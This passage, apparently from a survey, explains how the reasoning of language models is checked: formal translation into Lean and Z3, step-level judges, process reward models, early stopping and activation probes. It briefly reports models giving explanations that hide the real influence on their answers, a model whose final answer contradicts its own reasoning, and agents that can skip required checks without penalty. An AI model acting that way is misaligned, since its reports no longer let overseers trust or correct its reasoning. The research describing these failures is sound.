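People therefore still do much of this work. For *MathAdv* (2026), a benchmark for theorem provers, a language model translates each problem into Lean. A second language model and a human expert then compare the Lean statement with the original, and another expert reviews every statement that passes. This process is sensible for a benchmark, but it would be far too slow to apply to every step of every trace.

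### Training models to translate better

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent bad translations through training. They had DeepSeek-V4 Flash solve problems with Z3 and kept the attempts that reached the right answer with a meaningful program. They fine-tuned open Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on these attempts, then trained the models to prefer the good attempts over failed or poorly supported ones.

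The smallest model improved most. Over 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, its accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The share of its solver calls that ended in an error fell from 41% to 19%.

These figures don't measure how often the translations were faithful. Ganguly and colleagues judged whether a program represented the problem by checking that it contained at least a quarter of the problem's words. A program with "at least" in place of "at most" could get the same score. The filters for word overlap and trivial programs also made little difference to accuracy. On five difficult benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model got 58.5% right when fine-tuned with these filters and 58.3% without them.

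Ganguly and colleagues say that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves meaning. One reason is that no procedure can decide in every case whether two formulas in first-order logic are equivalent. The more basic problem is that most tasks come with a sentence but no correct formula to compare the translation with.

Still, the trained model sometimes caught its own bad assumptions. In one FOLIO problem, the premises imply that an animal called Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The expected answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out an animal that is both a rabbit and a turtle. The untrained model added the assumptions that rabbits and squirrels aren't turtles, and answered "false".

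The trained model added similar assumptions at first. Z3 then reported that the conclusion and its negation were both impossible, a sign that the premises contradicted each other. The model tested the premises alone, removed its own assumptions and answered "uncertain".

The untrained model's assumptions are true of real animals, but they count as mistakes here because the exercise is about what follows from the stated premises. In an ordinary question about animals, a checker that rejected the assumption that rabbits aren't turtles would raise many false alarms. Whether an added premise is acceptable depends on the task, and the solver has no information about that.

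### Premises that nobody stated

A faithful translation can still contain a false premise. VeriCoT can introduce one when it generates premises, and the trace itself can rely on assumptions it never states. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a way of writing out a solution that makes such assumptions easier to notice.

A language model rewrites the solution as a series of states. Each state lists what has been established so far and what remains to be found. Each change from one state to the next needs a reason that accounts for the whole change, which can be a citation of a known result, a computation, or a fact given in the problem. Other language models then judge each change, and a separate judge compares the first state with the problem.

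Suppose trace B moves from "14 rows with 20 seats each" to "280 open seats", with 14 × 20 = 280 as the reason. An equation checker would pass this step, but the judge should reject it because the computation doesn't show that the seats are open.

Saldivar and Slivinski argue that this format exposes every hidden premise. Either the premise appears in the new state without an adequate reason, or it is missing from the record even though the step needs it. A correct judge would reject the step in both cases. But the hard part of finding a hidden premise is noticing that something is missing, and they assume a judge that can do this.

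To measure how much the format helps a real judge, they planted one error in each of 95 proofs from 15 fields and had GPT-5.5 look for it, either step by step in this format or by reading the whole proof at once.

| Planted error | Found step by step | Found in the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
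| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

Nearly all of the improvement was in finding hidden premises, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted. This is good evidence that the format helps with this kind of error. However, a language model generated the planted errors, and natural ones may be harder to find.

The format had no clear advantage on ordinary problems. On 185 questions from a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, Theoria accepted 105 solutions, of which 96 matched the answer key (91.4%). Two language models that only rated their confidence in each answer did about as well, with 97 and 98 right among the 105 answers they rated highest. Theoria declined the other 80 solutions, though the original answer was right in 58 of them. Solutions that VeriCoT rejected in law and biomedicine also often had the right answer.

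### Errors that leave no trace in the record

Theoria's judges receive only the recorded states, the reasons and the problem. Saldivar and Slivinski state the resulting limit as a proposition: no verifier that works from the record alone can detect an error that changes none of the recorded states if every step still has an adequate reason.

For all the external checkers, a passed check covers only what reached the checker. Z3 works only with the formulas it receives, and the SymPy checker tests only the equations that get past its filters.

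Saldivar and Slivinski give two examples. In one, the first state misreads "at most" as "at least", and every later step follows correctly from that misreading. In the other, a word gradually changes its meaning. For instance, a trace might call a row "full" when all its seats are sold, and later conclude that nobody can find an empty seat there, even though some ticket holders may have stayed at home. If the translator writes "full" both times, the solver will treat the two meanings as one and pass the argument.

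A checker can detect these errors only by comparing the record with something outside it, such as the original question or a definition. Theoria's judge of the first state does this, but it is a language model and can misread the question too.

### Steps that the check skipped

A passed trace may contain untested steps. The SymPy checker never triggers on a trace with no testable equations, and Safe skips any step that GPT-4o classifies as needing no check. VeriCoT avoids this by failing any trace with a step it can't translate.

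When most steps go untested, a pass is weak evidence that the whole trace is correct. Even if a checker with perfect translations proves six of a solution's ten steps, the solution has about a 19% chance of containing an error if each of the other four steps has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The risk is higher if the untested steps are also the hardest to get right, which seems likely when they are hard to translate.

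A solution can also be incomplete when every written step is true. Suppose a model is asked to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. It writes n as 2k, gets 4k² + 2k, which is even, and concludes that the claim is proved. The algebra is right, but the model has considered only even values of n. A checker that tests each line separately for truth will find no error, because every line is true, including the final claim.

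If a model proves a claim only for even n but concludes that it holds for all n, a checker will catch the error only if it tests whether the conclusion follows from what the model proved. In Lean, the proof would be incomplete until it also covered odd n. But if the translator added "n is even" as a premise of the theorem, Lean would accept the proof of a weaker claim than the one the model made.

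### Which errors a check can reach

We can sort reasoning errors by what a checker needs in order to find them. Most of the examples below are variations on the hall problem.

| Error | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 12 × 20 = 220 | An exact tool that receives the equation |
| Inference | "Some tickets are unsold, so row 1 has an empty seat." | A solver or proof assistant with a faithful translation |
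| Premise | "A closed row still has ten usable seats." | The question, a trusted source or a judge |
| Reading | Forgetting the two closed rows | An independent reading of the question |
| Omitted case | The question allows two or three closed rows, and the trace considers only two. | A test of whether the conclusion covers all the cases |
| Strategy | Working out how many people fit in the lobby | A judgement about whether the step helps reach the goal |
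| Vague or evaluative language | "The hall will be comfortably full." | A definition that people agree on |

An exact tool can determine by itself whether a calculation is correct, and a solver can determine whether an inference is valid once somebody has translated it correctly. To catch other errors, somebody has to supply information or make a judgement. For example, the translator gives the solver the premise about the closed rows that is missing from trace B.

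A solver can check a vague claim only after we define its terms. If we define "comfortably full" as filling at least 70% of the open seats, a solver can confirm that 180 out of 240 is enough. But this only shows the claim is true under our definition. The model may have meant something else, and a reader may think a hall is comfortable only when it is half empty.

A checking system could send each kind of step to the tool that suits it. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest sending Theoria's computations to an algebra system or solver and its citations to Lean, although their current system uses language models to check both. This would make some verdicts exact, but it might not catch many more errors. The step-by-step judges missed one of the 20 arithmetic errors and three of the 32 hidden premises, and an algebra system would help only with the arithmetic. The system should also report which steps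 were proved and which were only approved by a model, because a single "passed" would hide the difference.

In a small test on graduate-level science questions, Theoria accepted all 7 solutions in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. Saldivar and Slivinski say this is because multi-step chemical synthesis is hard to write out as a series of justified changes. A chemistry solution can therefore fail because its reasoning doesn't fit the format, even if a chemist would accept it.

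### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A trace can meet the first three premises and still be unfaithful, meaning the model reached its answer another way. External checkers test only the text, so they would return the same result whether or not the trace is faithful.

In the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out a real influence on its answer. They wrote prompts with several worked multiple-choice examples, and arranged the options so that the right answer was always (A). The models then became more likely to choose (A) on a new question, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. These models were much weaker than current ones, so the result doesn't show how often this happens today.

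More recent work includes examples of models giving answers that differ from the conclusions they reached in their reasoning. In the problem about Max's design, DeepSeek-R1 reached "uncertain" in its reasoning but answered "true". The correct answer was "false". Even if a checker had confirmed that the reasoning led to "uncertain", we still wouldn't know why the model answered "true".

A model can also call a solver without needing the result. In the Sequent-Prover experiments, Ganguly and colleagues counted how often a right answer came with a solver verdict on a meaningful program. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model gave a right answer in 85.6% of its attempts, and a right answer with such a verdict in 76.5%. For about one in ten of its right answers, the solver provided no meaningful support, so the model must have found the answer another way. Even when there is a meaningful verdict,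 the model may have already known the answer.

If a trace contains a complete and correct proof, the theorem is true no matter how the model found it. But to use the trace to predict how the model will behave on other problems, or to find out what influenced its decision, we need to know whether the model relied on the steps it wrote.

We can test this by changing a step and letting the model continue. Suppose we replace 240 with 260 in a sound solution to the hall problem. If the model then answers 195, it probably used the number in the text. If it still answers 180 without pointing out the change, it probably got the answer from somewhere else, such as its own calculation from the question. But a model that relies on the text may also answer 180, if it silently corrects the false number.

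## What it costs to wait for the final answer

Checking the final answer avoids most of the difficulties of using solvers and proof assistants. Nobody has to translate the reasoning steps into formulas or skip the ones that are hard to translate.

If a model makes a mistake early on, the rest of the trace may be useless, and the user finds out only at the end. Even then, a wrong answer doesn't show where the mistake was. The final answer can also be right when some of the steps are wrong, as in trace C of the hall problem. And many tasks have no final answer that a program could check.

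### Text written after the first error

Mid-sized open models write a few thousand tokens per answer. In Elimelech and colleagues' experiments, the averages ranged from 1,753 to 3,320. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of about 2,100 to 5,100 for Phi-4-Reasoning, an open Microsoft model, on mazes, maps and programming tasks. Frontier models can reason for much longer. In OpenAI's October 2026 release, the average was the equivalent of about three hours per result.

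At 50 tokens per second, a 10,000-token trace takes 200 seconds. If the first error comes 30% of the way through and the model doesn't correct it, the remaining 140 seconds are probably wasted.

Errors tend to come early. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to math problems by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Experts marked the first wrong step in each. Faulty solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, averaged 6.8 steps, and many of the errors were in the first four. On two harder sets, faulty solutions averaged about nine steps, and many of the errors were in the second to sixth.

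The text after an error is often wrong too. Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, used a trained verifier to judge each sentence of answers to factual questions. Among answers with at least one false sentence, every sentence from the first false one onward was false in 26% of answers on one dataset and 49% on another.

### What stopping early can save

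Suppose a model's traces are L tokens long and a share p of them reach the right answer. If we restart until an answer passes the final check, we need 1/p attempts on average:

**tokens per right answer = L / p**

Now suppose a step check stops a share c of the doomed traces after a fraction f of their length. Good traces and undetected bad ones still run to the end:

**tokens per right answer = [pL + (1 − p)(cfL + (1 − c)L)] / p**

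If each trace is L = 10,000 tokens long and has a probability p = 0.5 of reaching the right answer, restarting after every wrong answer takes an average of 20,000 tokens per right answer. If a check stops a share c = 40% of failing traces at a fraction f = 30% of their length, failing traces use an average of 7,200 tokens instead of 10,000. An average attempt then uses 8,600 tokens, and a right answer takes 17,200. The share of tokens saved is (1 − p) × c × (1 − f), or 14%.

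False alarms reduce this saving because we generate part of a good trace and then discard it. If the check also stops 10% of the good traces at the same point, an average attempt uses 8,250 tokens and 45% of attempts succeed. The average number of tokens needed for one success then rises to about 18,300.

| Doomed traces stopped | Good traces stopped | Tokens per right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20,000 |
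| 40% | None | 17,200 |
| 40% | 10% | 18,300 |
| 40% | 22% | 20,100 |
| 80% | None | 14,400 |
| 80% | 10% | 15,200 |

At 40% coverage, the check stops being worthwhile when it interrupts slightly more than one in five good traces. So coverage and false alarms limit the saving, even if the check is instant and takes no computation.

This calculation assumes that every trace has the same length, that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that the final-answer check takes no compute and is always right. In practice, problems differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% of the time on the others, its average success rate is still 50%, but restarting uses an average of 55,600 tokens per problem because the hard ones take ten attempts each on average. A step check with 40% coverage and no false alarms saves 25% of the tokens on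 the hard problems, where p is 0.1, and less than 3% on the easy ones, where p is 0.9.

Checking also takes compute. The SymPy equation checker uses a negligible amount, but Safe needs about eight model calls per step. A checker can also repair a trace instead of stopping it. With the repairs of Elimelech and colleagues, Qwen3-30B needed about 5,200 tokens per right answer (tokens divided by accuracy), compared with about 5,300 without them.

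### Right answers from wrong steps

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The table shows how many of the solutions with right answers had at least one wrong step.

| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| MATH | Competition | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
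| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |

On the hardest set, a final-answer check would therefore accept more faulty solutions than sound ones, so a right answer to a hard problem is weak evidence that the steps are sound. A wrong answer is strong evidence of a wrong step, because in fewer than 1% of solutions was the final answer wrong when the experts found no error in the steps.

Some of the errors are gaps rather than false statements, because the experts also counted a missing condition or justification that affects the solution's validity. A model that guesses a pattern from a few cases could get the right number and still fail because it didn't justify the pattern. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five experts agreed on a label, so the rates cover only the clearer cases.

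The solutions are from 2024 models, and newer models may do better. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, about 16% of right answers by three 2026 frontier models had an error in the reasoning. But that study covered a different subject and used a stricter definition of an error, so the two results don't show a trend.

These rates also affect the token calculation. A trace with a wrong step can still end in the right answer, so even a perfect step check will stop some traces that would have succeeded. Suppose the check stops, at 30% of its length, every trace that contains an error, and that 51.8% of the traces that would end in a right answer contain an error, as on Omni-MATH. With L = 10,000 and p = 0.5 as before, a right answer takes about 19,400 tokens, only slightly less than the 20,000 for restarting alone. With the rate from MATH, it takes about 14,400.

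On the hardest problems, the main benefit of a step check is that the remaining solutions are sound. With restarts alone, a sound solution would take about 41,500 tokens on average, and we couldn't tell from the final-answer check which of the right answers were sound.

This matters little to someone who needs only the number of seats, but more to someone who wants to reuse a step, publish the argument, or train a model on the traces. Zheng and colleagues point out that rewarding only correct final answers in reinforcement learning also rewards the wrong steps that led to some of them.

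### Tasks with no answer to compare

On some tasks, a model can break a rule and still reach the right outcome. In the benchmark τ²-bench, for example, a model acts as a customer service agent, and Bhat and colleagues mention a rule that the agent must make certain checks before changing a customer's mobile data plan. The task score depends only on whether the agent makes the right change, so an agent that skips the checks loses no points.

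Other actions are hard to undo, so checking them at the end is too late. In the retail part of the same benchmark, a refund for a cancelled order must go back to the original payment source. A program can compare the refund's destination with that source before the agent sends the money. A check of the final state would find a mistake only after the money had gone to the wrong place.

Answers in prose are also difficult to check because there may be no single correct string to match. The questions Ko and colleagues worked with, for example, have several correct answers depending on how one reads them. A proof has the same problem unless it is in a formal language.

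### How researchers label single steps

A process reward model can score steps that no exact tool can check, because it takes the trace as input in the form of ordinary text. It doesn't need the right answer to do this, but training it requires many steps labelled as right or wrong. These labels can come from people, sampling, or a solver.

Labeling reasoning steps by hand is slow and needs skilled people. The step labels in PRM800K came from people who judged model-written solutions to MATH problems. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who still hesitated so often on hard problems that they had to be given reference solutions. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on the location of the error only 47.8% of the time.

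**Sampling.** Math-Shepherd samples a model's continuations from a step and labels the step by the share that reach the known right answer. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes a lot of computation. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so the 80 together contain about as much text as 36 complete solutions. For a solution with 100 steps of the same size, the total would be about 396 complete solutions, each ten times as long.

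The labels are also noisy. Suppose a rule samples eight continuations from a step and accepts the step if any of them succeeds. If the model has a 10% chance of finishing correctly from that step, the rule will accept it 57% of the time and reject it 43% of the time.

FoVer, a method from Kamoi and colleagues, labels reasoning steps without experts or repeated sampling. A model is given problems in formal logic or theorem proving and writes its solutions in a formal language from the start, so there is no prose to translate. The solver Z3 or the proof assistant Isabelle then labels each step.

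In one example, the premises are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C". The model first validly derives B from A and "if A then B". It then derives C from B and "if A then B". C follows from the premises, but the model cited the wrong rule, so the solver labels this step an error.

The FoVer dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Labelling that many steps with eight continuations each would take 320,000 model calls. FoVer needs no model calls for the labels once the model has written a solution in a valid format.

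### Do a solver's labels help with ordinary prose?

A process reward model trained this way is trained only on formal solutions, but people would mostly use it on prose. *VeriBound* (2026), a theoretical paper on such models, aims to bound their error on steps from new tasks when a formal tool labelled the training steps but may not suit the new tasks.

Kamoi and colleagues tested the transfer directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two open models from 2024, on FoVer's labels and comparing each with the same model before training. The first row of the table gives the AUROC for single steps in ProcessBench. The other rows give the percentage of problems solved when the model chooses among seven solutions by their lowest-scoring steps.

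| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting wrong steps (AUROC) | 0.67 → 0.77 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| Logic | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Schedules, tracking objects and sorting words | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |
| General knowledge, without mathematics | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |

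The labels clearly helped both models detect errors in prose. The gains in choosing a solution were much smaller, except for Llama on two kinds of task far from the training data. With Qwen3 4B, a newer model, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. Training on these labels may add little to what stronger models can already do, although starting at 86.5% also leaves less room for improvement.

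One printed example shows the transfer. The question is when Sarah could have gone to an art show, given that Lisa saw her at the office from 11am to 2pm. The solution includes the wrong conclusion that 11am to 2pm is the only option that fits. The Llama model gave this step a score of 0.94 before training and 0.06 after.

In another example, a solution rounds 5.444… to 5.44 without harming the rest of the argument. The step's score fell from 1.00 to 0.68 after training. Kamoi and colleagues warn that formal labels may make a model too strict, so the model could raise some of the same false alarms as an exact tool.

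These experiments don't show that solver-made labels can replace human ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still finds human or similarly detailed labels important for ProcessBench. Of the models it compares, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on step labels at large scale, did best overall, while a model trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

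That comparison uses ProcessBench's main measure, F1, which is the harmonic mean of how often a model finds the first wrong step in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a sound one. If a model gets 60% of the faulty solutions and 90% of the sound ones right, its F1 is 72%. If it accepts every solution, its F1 is zero.

### Training on answers that Lean accepts

In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025) use a proof assistant's verdicts to choose training examples for a model that solves problems. Two versions of GPT-4o each answer a synthetic math question, GPT-4o translates the answers into Lean, and Lean tests the steps. If both answers pass, the model learns to imitate them. If one passes and Lean refutes a step in the other, the model learns to prefer the first. If both fail, the researchers discard the pair.

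When Lean can't run a translation, GPT-4o gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. This raised the share of translations that run from 60% to 87%. The retries stop as soon as Lean returns a verdict, even a negative one, so they are less risky than retrying until a step passes. But a translation can run without being faithful to the original. Questions caused more trouble than answers. In a sample of 2,000, 30% failed at the stage where GPT-4o translates the question and compares the result with the original.

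Training on 3,508 examples helped older models most. Llama 2 7B went from 39.4% to 59.4% on MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 82.4% to 83.8% on GSM8K. Mistral 7B got slightly worse on GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 10.0% to 13.3% on the 2024 AIME, a school competition with 30 problems, so it solved one more problem than before.

The main comparison is with the same models before training, so the gains could come from imitating GPT-4o as much as from Lean's checks. Training the models on the same number of GPT-4o answers, chosen only by their final result, would help separate the two effects.

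### Using a copy of the model to find the claims

Interwhen, the method of Bhat and colleagues, looks for errors during generation without requiring a fixed format. After every 40 blank lines, the system copies the model's current state and prompts the copy to list what the trace has established so far, such as the moves through a maze. A program tests the list while the original model keeps writing. If the program finds a violation, the system deletes everything written since it made the copy, adds an explanation of the error and lets the model continue. After five failed corrections, it returns "No solution".

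In practice, the copy rarely misread the trace. On mazes, 5 of about 12,000 extracted states were wrong and 15 were missing.

Bhat and colleagues compared interwhen with a final-answer check that used the same test programs. Qwen3-30B had up to four attempts per problem with either method, and the interwhen version also checked the final answer. Token use is relative to one ordinary answer and includes the tokens for extraction.

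| Task | Accuracy: answer check → interwhen | Tokens: answer check → interwhen |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 99.5% → 99.5% | 106% → 69% |
| Large logic puzzles | 97.4% → 99.5% | 145% → 117% |
| Mazes | 88.8% → 97.9% | 100% → 133% |
| Maps | 74.8% → 85.3% | 100% → 154% |
| Writing code | 64.0% → 76.5% | 216% → 226% |
| Writing specifications | 33.3% → 42.3% | 270% → 279% |

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, so a program can check an answer completely. Interwhen reached the same accuracy on this game with about 35% fewer tokens. Stopping failing traces early can't explain most of the reduction, because Qwen3-30B already solved 95% of the problems in one attempt. If failed traces were about as long as the others, stopping all of them immediately would cut tokens by only about 5%. The successful traces must have become shorter too, perhaps because the feedback kept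 the model from repeating itself.

The answer check made almost no difference on the mazes and maps. Its token use stayed at 100%, so it almost never led to another attempt. Each answer is one of four options, and a program probably can't judge the chosen letter without solving the problem. Interwhen's better results on these tasks therefore show the value of having something to check more than the value of checking early.

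On the telecommunications part of τ²-bench, Qwen3-30B's score rose from 32% to 88%, and it used 3% fewer tokens. Programs written from the company's policy alone raised the score only to 42%. It reached 71% after Bhat and colleagues studied some of the agent's runs and added rules that the policy had left out or misstated. The rest of the gain came from a small model that reads the request and lists the actions needed. Because the rules were adapted to the benchmark, the result would probably be worse for a new company with an untested policy.

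Model-based extraction can also cause false alarms, and Bhat and colleagues analyse when these outweigh the benefit of checking. They assume that at each step, a sound trace has some chance of going wrong and a faulty one has some chance of recovering. A check changes these chances by triggering feedback, which can repair a faulty trace or spoil a sound one.

For example, suppose that at each step a sound trace has a 5% chance of going wrong and a faulty one has a 2% chance of recovering. In the long run, the trace is sound 29% of the time. Now add a check that flags 40% of faulty states and 10% of sound ones. If its feedback repairs half of the faulty traces it interrupts and spoils a fifth of the sound ones, the trace is sound 77% of the time. If the feedback repairs only 5% of the faulty traces and spoils half of the sound ones, the trace is sound 25% of the time, which is worse than with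 no check. Where false alarms are likely, Bhat and colleagues suggest milder feedback that asks the model to consider a correction only if it seems appropriate.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

In Streaming-VR, the method of Ko and colleagues, a second language model checks whether each new sentence is true. If it judges a sentence false, a third model rewrites that sentence before it becomes part of the context for the next one. Ko and colleagues compare this with a version that waits for the whole answer and rewrites all of it if any sentence is false.

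The two versions produced answers of about the same quality, but the one that rewrote single sentences used 39.8% fewer rewriting tokens on one dataset and 31.5% fewer on the other. With small open models as verifier and rewriter, correcting a wrong answer took 3.07 seconds on average instead of 5.98.

These percentages leave out the tokens for writing and verifying the original answer, which are the same in both versions. With those tokens included, the total for Llama 3.1 8B answering without documents falls by 17%, from 320 to 266 tokens per answer. These figures also assume that the verifier reads each sentence only once. If it reread the answer from the start each time a sentence was added, it would process 55 sentences instead of 10 for a ten-sentence answer. Storing its earlier computations avoids most of that work but uses memory.

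These experiments used factual questions with answers about 60 to 160 tokens long, so the savings may be quite different for long mathematical traces.

The quality of the result depended mostly on which model did the rewriting. When GPT-4o rewrote answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of factual accuracy rose from 23.7 to 29.4. When Llama 3.1 8B verified and rewrote its own answers, the measure fell slightly, from 23.7 to 23.3. When GPT-4o rewrote its own answers, the measure fell from 34.8 to 29.4, which Ko and colleagues attribute to overcorrection.

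## Reading correctness from the model's own activations

A process reward model, or any other language model acting as a judge, has to read a trace before scoring it. This repeats work done by the model that wrote the trace, which already computed hidden states for every token based on the question and all the text so far. If those hidden states also indicate whether the reasoning is right, a small classifier can use them with almost no extra computation. A simple probe multiplies each of, say, 4,096 numbers by a weight, while a reward model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications to read a single token.

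Such a signal could come from training. Models learn to predict text, and the text after a mistake often differs from the text after a correct step. It may contain a correction, doubt or a second attempt. Training may therefore lead a model to represent whether the text so far contains a mistake.

The text also contains less information than the computation behind it. Suppose a model working out 12 × 20 gives 240 a probability of 0.7 and 220 a probability of 0.3. If it samples from these probabilities, it will write 220 in about three traces out of ten. Someone reading one of those traces can't see that the model gave 240 a higher probability. Trace B's mistake may be harder to detect from the probabilities, because a model that overlooks the closed rows can be just as confident in 280 as in a correct result.

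Companies that sell access to closed models usually return text and at most a few token probabilities. Outsiders therefore can't use most of these methods on closed models, and all the experiments below use open ones.

### Confidence from token probabilities

The simplest internal signal is the set of probabilities that the model gives to its possible next tokens. Entropy measures how spread out they are:

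**H = −Σ P(j) log P(j)**

The sum runs over all possible tokens j. If 240 has a probability of 0.9 and 220 has 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If both have 0.5, it is 0.69. Entropy also rises when only the wording is uncertain, such as when "so" and "thus" would both fit, even though the choice doesn't affect the reasoning.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a related measure to decide which traces to stop. Their method, DeepConf, computes a confidence for each position from the k most likely tokens:

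**C = −(1/k) × [log P(1) + … + log P(k)]**

Confidence, the average of −log P over the top k tokens, is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens are then very unlikely and their large −log P values raise the average. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a confidence of 1.20, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.69.

An average over a whole trace can hide a short bad passage, so DeepConf averages over a moving window of 2,048 tokens. It then works as follows for each problem:

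1. The model writes 16 complete traces, and the program records the lowest window confidence in each.
2. The program sets a threshold that would keep either the top 90% or the top 10% of these traces.
3. The model writes more traces, and the program stops any whose window confidence falls below the threshold.
4. The finished traces vote on the answer, with more weight for confident ones. Sampling ends when one answer has a large enough share of the vote or when the budget runs out.

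The stricter threshold depends on only one or two traces, the top 10% of 16. Fu and colleagues also observe that confidence drops around words such as "wait" and "think again". Those words can mark the point where a model catches its own mistake, so some of the stopped traces might have recovered.

On AIME 2025, DeepConf used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than a majority vote among 512 traces. Even with that saving, it used the equivalent of about 78 full traces per problem. The method saves tokens both by cutting off weak traces and by sampling fewer traces once the answers agree.

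To test how well confidence identifies good traces, Fu and colleagues also let the model finish all 512, which saves no tokens. The table compares an ordinary majority vote with a weighted vote among only the 10% of traces in which the model was most confident over the last 2,048 tokens.

| Competition | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 → 93.3 | 85.3 → 89.4 | 96.7 → 97.4 |
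| AIME 2025 | 82.3 → 87.4 | 80.1 → 80.2 | 97.0 → 99.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.6 → 83.9 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 92.9 → 88.9 |

Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The 99.9% in the paper's abstract is about one problem better than majority vote, and the same model did about one problem worse on HMMT. DeepSeek-8B's gain of four problems there is more convincing. Fu and colleagues warn that relying on a few traces can fail when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

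DeepConf saves tokens only when the alternative is sampling many traces. DEER (2025) uses confidence to shorten a single trace, stopping the model once it seems to have its answer. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) reports new tests of DEER on open models. Average token use fell by 55% in one set of results but by only 2.5% in another, where three of the five benchmarks showed no reduction.

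### A linear probe on two numbers

Token probabilities reflect only what the model is about to write. A probe can use the rest of the hidden state, but it has to learn from examples which states go with right and wrong reasoning. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

**p = σ(w·h + b)**

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. To compute w·h, we multiply each entry of h by its weight and add the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns w·h + b into a number between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability that the reasoning is right.

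Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, h = (1.2, −0.5), and the probe had w = (0.8, 1.0) and b = −0.3. Then:

- w·h = 0.8 × 1.2 + 1.0 × (−0.5) = 0.46
- w·h + b = 0.46 − 0.3 = 0.16
- p = σ(0.16) = 0.54

The probe gives this trace a 54% chance of being right. If the trace was right, its training label is 1 and the error is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. Training then adds a multiple of 0.46 × h to the weights and the same multiple of 0.46 to b. With a multiple of 1, the new weights are (1.35, 0.77), the new b is 0.16, and the same hidden state now gets p = 0.80. If the trace was wrong, training would instead move the weights and b in the opposite direction. After many examples, the weights settle on the combination of entries that best separates right traces from wrong ones.

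For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 values to learn. The model itself doesn't change.

### Stopping at an intermediate answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, checks it and tries again. On the hall problem, it might write 210, account for the closed rows and get 180, then check 180 twice more. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether such intermediate answers were correct in six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

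The researchers divided each trace into attempts, using words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of a new one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each attempt and compared it with the known solution. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the answer was right from the last layer's hidden state at the attempt's final token. About 1,000 problems per dataset gave roughly 4,000 to 9,000 labelled answers for each model. The probes could include a small extra layer, but many of the best ones were linear. Like a final-answer check, the labels measure only whether the answer is right, not whether the steps are.

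For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. Probes on larger models generally did better. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME, although that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

The probes were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a score near 0.8 were right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers with similar scores and averages the gap between score and accuracy. For example, suppose 100 answers have a score of 0.9 and 85 are right, while another 100 have a score of 0.6 and 63 are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.03, so the error is 0.04. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say their probes' error stayed below 0.1, but their results range from 0.01 to 0.14.

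A probe can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. About 77% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so a probe that gave every answer a score of 0.77 would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

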